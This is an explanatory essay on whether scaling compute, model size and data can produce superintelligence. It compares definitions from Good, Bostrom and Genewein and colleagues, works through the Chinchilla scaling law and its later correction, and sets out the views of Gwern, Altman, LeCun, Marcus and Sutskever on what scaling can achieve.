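# Can Scaling Alone Produce Superintelligence, and Does the Definition Settle the Answer?

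## What "scaling" and "superintelligence" mean

A central claim in the debate over the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is that scaling, meaning larger models with more computing power and more data, is enough to produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether this is true depends on how both terms are defined. If "scaling" includes every improvement made to AI while computers grow, the claim amounts to little more than saying that superintelligence is possible. The claim is much bolder if the term covers only bigger versions of one fixed method. Definitions of "superintelligence" also vary. Some authors require a system to outperform the cleverest individual and others an entire research field, so a person can accept the claim under the lower standard and reject it under the higher one.

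### How developers train a language model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each one is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, and a model's size is the number of weights it has.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and runs it through the network piece by piece. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next piece. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of pieces the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any passage, including a half-finished proof or computer program.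 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A base model is trained to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions well. This stage, called post-training, often starts with examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are rewarded or penalised and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements of which answer is better or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training with automatic checks has helped to produce "reasoning systems", models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

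*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pre-training as the most compute-intensive part. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the model people use does not keep learning from its work.

### What there is to scale

Developers can scale a model by increasing its number of weights, the amount of training data, or both. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, depends on these two quantities. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is about six operations per weight per piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the model and the data quadruples the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have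 probably passed 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of roughly $500 million in computing resources each. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.

Inference compute is the computing power that a finished model uses to answer. A developer can increase it without changing the weights, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times and keep the best attempt. The same report includes results for s1, a small reasoning model whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose as it used more computation per question. A developer can also run more copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues point out that extra copies make no individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of them might achieve far more than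 one could. Whether that counts as scaling to superintelligence depends on whether a million cooperating copies count as one system, which Genewein and colleagues allow.

Reasoning systems also show why a claim about "more of the same" needs a date. Developers changed the method when they first added a stage that rewards correct chains of reasoning, and they scaled it when they later spent ten times as much on that stage. Someone who said in 2020 that scaling alone would suffice meant scaling pre-training, while someone who says so in 2026 means scaling a method with several more components, so the two can disagree even when they use the same words.

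Effective compute, a popular measure, combines scaling with new methods. It multiplies physical computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). The first two factors multiply physical compute by 3.75 a year, and the third comes from people inventing better methods. Extrapolating the whole product therefore treats new methods as scaling. Below, "scaling alone" means more compute, size and data with the same method, and "scaling in the broad sense" includes new methods.

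### Good, Bostrom and the height of the bar

The idea of superintelligence is older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition that later writers adopted: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields included scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open how such an intellect would be built.

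Both definitions are hard to apply to a particular machine, partly because neither specifies exactly which tasks count. Good requires all intellectual activities but gives no list, and it is unclear whether comforting a friend or running a kitchen belongs on it. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. This matters for present systems because they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, clearly fails both definitions. A system that beat every scientist at science but could not manage a difficult conversation would be harder to classify.

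The humans with whom the machine is compared have also changed. Good and Bostrom's early work use the best individual humans. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* refers only to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying which humans. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard by using tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They also restrict these experts to the technology of 2010. Without that restriction, the humans could in principle build a superintelligence to do the task, and no machine could ever be shown to surpass them.

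| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Any individual, however clever | "Far" |
| Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, with 2010 technology | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |

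A machine that outperformed every living physicist, engineer and novelist individually, but was outperformed by a large corporation or a whole scientific discipline, would meet the criteria in the top two rows but not the bottom one.

Definitions of superintelligence are vaguest about how far it must exceed human intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) collects some of the proposed figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Loosemore and Goertzel ask for general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither proposal has an agreed unit. It is hard to know what evidence would distinguish a mind fifty times as intelligent as a person's from one a hundred times as intelligent without first specifying what is being measured.

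Any definition of superintelligence also depends on what "intelligence" means. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence notes that Bostrom does not define the word, and defines it himself as using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. By that standard, a system that solved problems only by using enormous amounts of power might not seem very intelligent, whatever it achieved. Bostrom's own wording varies between "much smarter than" in one text and "greatly outperforms" in Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*. "Smarter" suggests a quality inside the mind that explains its successes, while "outperforms" refers to the successes themselves.

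### Claims about words and claims about the world

That difference matters because a definition can make a sentence true regardless of the facts. "A best-selling novel sells many copies" is a tautology, true because of what "best-selling" means, so no sales figures could refute it. "A heavily advertised novel sells many copies" is an empirical claim that may well be false, and a publisher can check it against sales figures.

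The troublesome cases lie between these two. Suppose someone makes the claim about advertising, hears of an expensive campaign for a book that nobody bought, and replies that the advertising was not effective. If "effective" means only that the book sold, no flop could disprove the claim, and a publisher can learn nothing from it. This shift is easy to miss because the words hardly change. Effective compute carries a similar risk, since researchers measure its efficiency component by the performance a system reaches.

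Definitions can also legitimately support steps in arguments about superintelligence. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. Given his definition, that step is sound. Bostrom reasons similarly in Edge's *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), where he calls superintelligence the last invention humans would need to make because it would "by definition" be much better at inventing. Neither definition establishes that such a machine can exist, that a larger language model would be one, or that its successors would arrive quickly. Those are empirical questions, and asking what observation would make a speaker withdraw a claim is a useful way to tell whether the speaker is still discussing them.

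### Three readings of the claim

On the strictest reading, "scaling alone suffices" means that the method used at a stated date will produce superintelligence if developers add enough compute, model size and data. This claim could prove false if, for example, developers scaled up the same method a thousandfold and its abilities levelled off short of superintelligence. A lack of money, chips or data would not refute the claim, because it would stop the experiment before anyone learned the answer.

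On a more generous reading, scaling suffices when combined with methods not yet discovered. How specific this claim is depends on which methods it allows. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach, such as models that keep learning after release, from paradigm shifts, such as an entirely new architecture. Both go beyond scaling alone. Someone who expects to need only a few evolutions is making a definite prediction, but someone who allows any discovery is predicting little more than that humans will eventually build superintelligence.

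The claim can also mean that scaling suffices because AI systems will find the missing methods. Developers would then need to scale only until they had a capable AI researcher, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would lead from there to superintelligence. Good described something like this when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, on principles he declined to guess. This reading requires that scaling produce such a researcher, which is the strict reading with a lower target, and that the research then yield enough to reach superintelligence. It does not require the stronger hypothesis that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Thorstad lists Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers, Bostrom and Russell among the defenders of that hypothesis, and argues that the growth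 assumptions behind it lack support. A reader could agree with him and still think that AI systems will find the missing methods slowly.

Whether scaling is enough also depends on whether it starts from the models of 2026 or from a human-level system, which nobody has yet built. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach even artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Yet they also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast copies of a human-level system would amount to superintelligence.

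### Who holds what

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, think scaling is enough, or nearly so. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast added up gains from compute and algorithms and then relied on automated AI research, so it belongs with the two looser readings. People who hold this view often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The essay argues that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human expertise, but it doesn't claim that making language models larger is enough.

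Others think something more is needed. The computer scientist Yann LeCun favors systems that learn a model of the physical world, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favors combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. These views are compatible with thinking superintelligence is possible. If "scaling" is read to include methods not yet discovered, some of these critics may agree with their usual opponents.

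The remaining position questions the concept of intelligence itself. The economist Robin Hanson compared "intelligence", as a supposed general power to get things done, to a general "betterness", and doubted that such a broad label refers to one thing that a machine could try to increase. Thorstad names Nunn and Prinz among commentators who question whether general intelligence is a sound concept. He accepts the concept for the sake of argument, but asks for clarification when a claim depends on intelligence having grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years.

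## The case that scaling is enough

The case for scaling begins with a measurement that does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Researchers measure a language model's error in predicting text, then train a larger model on more text and measure the error again. The error falls smoothly enough that developers use small training runs to forecast the results of larger ones. People who think scaling is enough also argue that a system must have acquired the abilities that went into human writing if it can predict that writing well enough. The measurements are good within limits that researchers have partly identified, but the inference from prediction to ability is much harder to check.

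### What a scaling law states

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law. Working at the AI laboratory DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts). They then looked for the constants that best matched their results to this formula:

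L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these penalties are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

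The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many weights multiplies the size penalty by 10^−0.34, or 0.46, and using ten times as much text multiplies the data penalty by 10^−0.28, or 0.52. Together, these changes lower the loss to 1.81 and require a hundred times as much training compute.

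The hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 6%, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. But a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%, so the increase removes half of the error that any model could remove. Another hundredfold increase would remove about half of what remained. Supporters of scaling can point out that, under the formula, improvement never stops, while sceptics can reply that each hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only about half as much as the one before.

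### How later work changed the formula

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The constants fitted these points badly because the fitting program had stopped too early and because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It also removes a contradiction, since it implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Chinchilla had used, while the original constants implied about 70.

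| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the corrected constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The loss still declines smoothly, but less improvement is possible because the estimated loss of a perfect predictor is higher.

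Researchers have also revised the advice that follows from the formula. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that each should grow roughly threefold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of text to weights then stays nearly constant as compute grows because α and β are almost equal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set them equal and obtained 0.353 on a different collection of web text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

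A more serious question for anyone forecasting superintelligence is how far the formula can be reliably extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when it was fitted to smaller runs and used to predict larger ones, its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The bottom row of the table assumes about two million times the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments, so it is best read as an illustration. The formula also covers only pre-training, which by 2026 is one of several expensive stages.

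### Lower loss and greater ability

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and Chinchilla shows how loosely that can be connected to other abilities. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of compute in training but had four times as many weights and far less text. Chinchilla predicted text better in all 19 parts of a large test collection, including the part made up of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. That was already above the 63.4% that 73 experienced forecasters had expected of the best model more than a year later. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. Some of these differences may be chance, but a developer could not have predicted from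 the two losses alone which exam scores would improve.

Supporters of scaling therefore need a reason to expect prediction to lead to general ability. Two informal essays offered one before the 2022 formula existed.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods are better than built-in expertise. He explained that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers working on a project of a few years tend to treat the available amount as fixed. Building in human knowledge then looks like the best way to make progress, until much larger computers arrive and a simpler method works better. *The Bitter Lesson* cites the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only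 methods that let a system discover the world's complexity for itself.

This is good evidence about which kinds of method to pursue. It is weaker evidence that scaling alone is enough, because someone still had to invent each winning method. A researcher could accept everything Sutton wrote and, for the same reasons, expect another method to overtake today's language models.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

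In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He called this the "strong scaling hypothesis" and contrasted it with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then scale the parts.

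Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that year. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and used much the same design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. He took this as a sign that scale alone produces abilities that researchers had expected to need special mechanisms.

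Gwern explained the mechanism by following a model through training. It first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. These regularities are easy to learn and reduce the error quickly. The remaining errors are harder to reduce because the model must keep track of people, causes and arguments. Keeping "he" and "she" consistent throughout a passage improves prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss), and noticing that a character who died earlier cannot now speak improves it by far less. Gwern considers these final small gains the most valuable because they require most of what people call intelligence.

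Scale matters here because shortcuts such as memorising stop working when there is enough data. A network could memorise thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent a general procedure for addition, so with little data memorising is easier. It cannot memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough examples the general procedure becomes easier. Gwern cited a similar pattern in video games. Agents trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

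As stated, the argument leads only to roughly human ability, because Gwern's benchmark was how well a person predicts text. A defender can extend it by pointing out that writing contains measurements, proofs and historical outcomes that the writer looked up or spent years finding. Predicting these before reading them would take more skill than writing them down, so a perfect predictor would need more than human ability.

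Gwern argued that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but he acknowledged that this did not show that training would ever reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, the required models might be impossibly large, or a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut GPT-3's loss by about 30%, but he did not know what new capabilities that would bring, and he knew of nobody who did.

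Gwern's later record is mixed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported in 2022 that the curves had still not bent, and he has since added notes on how his predictions fared. He had expected that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images altered to mislead them, but by 2025 nobody had shown this. He had also expected models that keep learning after release, and noted that research still supported this but that developers did not yet use it. He did better with mathematics, where he suggested that automated proof might be close to a sudden advance. By autumn 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs that a computer can check. But Gwern had expected this advance to come from large models combined with written-out reasoning and a search through possible proofs, so it is evidence for scaling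 in the broad sense more than for scaling alone.

### What a logarithm costs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He meant chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so on this account each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Altman did not say what the factor is or how to measure a step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the largest training runs at roughly $500 million. If the factor is ten, the next four steps would cost $5 billion, $50 billion, $500 billion and $5 trillion at constant prices.

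Falling prices partly offset this. If computing hardware gives 1.5 times as much for the same money each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a developer with a flat budget can buy ten times as much computing power in a little under six years. If spending also grows 2.5 times a year, that takes about 21 months, as long as investors keep paying. Altman's second, more optimistic observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That figure includes better algorithms as well as cheaper hardware, so it describes more than scaling alone. It also concerns the price of using existing abilities, and new ones might not become cheaper at the same rate.

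Altman expects the spending to continue because, he claims, the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Logarithmic returns justify ever larger investments only if the value of each step rises at least as fast as its cost. Altman had an obvious interest in persuading investors that it does, and a smooth loss curve cannot show whether he is right.

The logarithm does fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula if every halving of the removable error counts as one step in intelligence, because each step then takes about a hundred times as much compute as the last. But nobody has shown that halvings are the right steps to count. If intelligence is measured by the fall in loss itself, each hundredfold increase in compute adds less than the one before, and the gains shrink toward zero.

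### The argument from universal prediction

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that better prediction could lead to superintelligence. Their argument starts from an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. This predictor considers every process a computer could carry out that might have produced the data so far. It starts by giving simpler processes more weight, then shifts weight toward those whose predictions come true. Given the numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16, it would favour the rule "square the position" over longer rules that also fit. No other method makes smaller prediction errors overall when averaged over all computable processes, with simpler ones counting for more.

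No computer can run this procedure in full. But Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that a large network trained to reduce its prediction error on sufficiently broad data could, in principle, approximate it as closely as one likes. They also cite results suggesting that such a predictor could supply most of what is needed for AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best decisions on average across all computable environments. Pre-training on much of the internet then looks like a limited version of universal prediction that improves with scale. Developers would add planning and search to turn the predictor into an agent, much as they already do.

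This argument means the case for scaling rests on more than extrapolating a curve, but it applies only in the limit and gives no rate of approach. Gwern raised this worry in 2020, noting that some algorithms solve AI in theory but require computers larger than the universe. Genewein and colleagues concede that approximating the ideal agent by brute force requires very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. For scaling to be enough, networks must also be able to represent the solution, and training algorithms must be able to find it. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and observe that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning.

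Their reservation about search is more damaging to the strict claim. Genewein and colleagues report that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. So even if intelligence consists largely of searching through possible plans and explanations, more compute need not mean more intelligence. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work, and a hundredfold increase in compute adds little more than one extra move. Chess programs became strong because they learned or were given ways to discard bad lines early and to judge a position without playing it out. The search that beat Kasparov did this too, so Sutton's example is compatible with this objection.

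Supporters of scaling reply that a large network can learn such shortcuts from data. Genewein and colleagues note that it can also store solutions it has computed once and use them to guide later searches. Scaling alone may still suffice if bigger training runs reliably produce the shortcuts, but not if people have to keep inventing them.

### Digital advantages and the argument from copies

Even if individual models get no smarter, more compute gives AI systems advantages that people cannot match. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds, and that faster hardware would speed up their thinking as well as their reading. Their working memory can grow far beyond a person's. An operator can copy a system with everything it has learned, pause it, or move it to a better computer, and identical copies can pool what they learn. A human expert needs decades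 to train a successor, who has to start from the beginning.

Some of these advantages may be smaller than they appear. Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that machines with fast connections may never need to form them. Shared experience also has limits, since a recording of someone else's decisions does not always contain the information needed to learn how to make them.

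The most direct route from these advantages to superintelligence is to run a very large number of copies. A million copies of a human-level system, running at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of work in a year. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, the group to beat might be fifty thousand experts working for ten years, or 500,000 person-years. The copies would do that much work in about 18 days. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the cost of compute for a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Most of that saving comes from better algorithms. If only hardware costs fell, by a factor of 1.5 each year, the job would still cost about $17 million.

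The argument is strong about quantity, but it starts from an existing human-level system, so it is not evidence that scaling today's models will produce one.

An equal number of working hours also doesn't guarantee equal results. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person, but the humans in their standard are experts, and a million people of average mathematical ability might never find a proof that one specialist could. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level systems to be superhuman at many tasks, which would narrow this gap but might not close it. Human organisations also benefit from their members' different knowledge and habits. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical copies can achieve something similar, and they treat the organisation of such collectives as a separate route to superintelligence. Adding more copies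 also won't speed up some work, such as experiments on living organisms, because the biological processes take a fixed amount of time.

If the argument succeeds, the resulting collective meets Genewein and colleagues' definition, even though its members are no smarter than before. Bostrom's early definition is stricter. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they do worse than a single person at some things, such as real-time conversation. A collective of copies could have one member hold the conversation, but that member would converse only as well as a human.

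## The case that scaling is not enough

Critics of scaling doubt that making today's models larger will ever produce the human-level system that the argument from copies depends on, but they disagree about what is missing. Some say the models lack an ability that a new kind of training might supply, while others point to a shortage of data or reliable feedback that could hold back almost any method.

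### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. He wants systems to learn how the world works by observing it and acting in it. Before leaving Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to the news site Transformer in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

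His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA system compresses what it observes into a more abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary, rather than about raw data such as the next word or pixel. When a glass falls off a table, a child can predict that it will break, but nobody can predict where each shard will land. A system that had to predict every pixel would spend much of its effort trying to predict where the shards land.

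In LeCun's plan, a second system uses the first to simulate an action before trying it, then learns from the consequences. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, moved unfamiliar objects on command. So far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as "launch in a new market", by breaking them into smaller steps.

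Genewein and colleagues mention a related problem with learning to act from records of other people's decisions. Suppose a model trains on hospital notes that list each treatment but leave out what the doctor saw at the bedside. In the notes, a strong drug is a sign that the patient was very ill. If the model learns this pattern and then picks the strong drug, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the patient is very ill. More notes of the same kind would strengthen the pattern without adding what the doctor saw. Developers can reduce the problem by letting a model act and observe the results, which reinforcement learning already does in part.

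Gary Marcus puts more of the blame on the design. He argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model relies on sequence prediction for everything. R&D World reports his claim that such systems often fail on kinds of things they weren't trained on, a point he says he first made in 1998. Marcus prefers hybrid and specialised systems, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. Richard Sutton has praised him for arguing that language models have limits. This praise is consistent with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, although R&D World presents it as a reversal.

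Marcus also says that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and he is right that nothing guarantees a fitted curve will continue. His evidence that the curve has already bent is weaker. He cites two disappointing releases, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, but a product can disappoint for many reasons, and later models have proved several sceptical predictions wrong. Genewein and colleagues find that the faults critics cite most often are less severe in newer models, though partly because developers extended the method.

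Sam Altman replied to LeCun that world models matter for uses such as robotics but that the data support continued scaling. In the same talk, reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that demand good judgement. Supporters of world models blame that weakness on the models' poor grasp of cause and effect.

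How much this matters for superintelligence depends on the definition. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so poor physical skills would be a smaller obstacle under it than under Genewein and colleagues' broader definition.

### Learning quickly, and after release

Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled one recipe, pre-training, from about 2020 to 2025. Companies liked this recipe, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. But pre-training data are finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do. He therefore expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

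Sutskever's main reason for doubting that scaling is enough is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes a programming error by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first, even though such models do very well on hard tests. To explain this, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

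More reinforcement learning may not close the gap. In its basic form, a model learns nothing from a long attempt at a problem until a grader scores the result at the end, so each attempt uses a lot of computing power and teaches the model little. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a queen can tell before the game ends that something went wrong. But he thinks a value function only speeds up what reinforcement learning could do without one, so it would not fix poor generalisation.

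Driving gives a rough measure of how differently people and machines learn. Transformer notes that Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far. This overstates the gap, because the system could already drive when it covered many of those miles, and a teenager brings years of seeing and moving to the first lesson. But the gap is too large for these two factors to explain entirely.

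Sutskever's alternative would also change what developers try to build. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and learns a job by doing it. At release, such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition, since it would not yet outdo the best people in practically every field. It might meet the definition later without any further increase in scale.

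Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replies that humans prove efficient learning is possible, and he expects AI researchers, increasingly automated, to work out fairly quickly how to achieve it. He is defending the claim that scaling will produce machines able to discover the missing method, but he concedes that a method is missing. Sutskever's position is also milder than many headlines suggested. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He has not said publicly what it is, and his company depends on finding it.

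After pre-training, developers began scaling reinforcement learning. Former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek once believed that doing this at large scale was the last missing piece, but now says it has not led to AGI, according to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### Concepts that nobody has written down

Even a fast learner might be limited by the ideas it learns from. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Language models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed and put into symbols. According to the hypothesis, models can recombine these concepts but cannot form new basic ones, because something that experiences the world must first connect symbols to physical reality.

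Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model, starting without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. If they are right, high scores on current tests show mastery of what humans already know, but are little evidence of whether models will go beyond it.

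The intuition is plausible, but it doesn't isolate what the model lacks, because no single human made that leap either. More than two centuries of instruments, experiments and mathematics separated Newton from Einstein, and a brilliant person locked in a library in 1650 would probably have failed too. A fairer test would be whether a model that knew Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments could arrive at Newton's theory of gravitation. Newton managed that step, so a model's failure would be more informative.

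Altman points to an OpenAI model that disproved a long-standing conjecture, and concludes that language models can find new knowledge. This is only indirect evidence against Lerchner's hypothesis, which concerns new concepts, as force once was, because a model could disprove a conjecture using existing concepts. But Genewein and colleagues give no test for telling a new concept from a clever recombination of existing ones. Without such a test, a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any counterexample as recombination.

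The barrier might also slow progress without stopping it. A system that forms its own concepts must test them against reality, and faster computers do not speed up every experiment. Genewein and colleagues suggest that intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science, although they think the argument from copies could still hold.

### The supply of human text

The data shortage is easier to quantify. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and they consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text.

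With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.848 for a model with 7 trillion weights trained on 140 trillion tokens of text. If the text ran out at 14 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.850, because enlarging a model does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data. The calculation assumes that developers find no substitute for human text.

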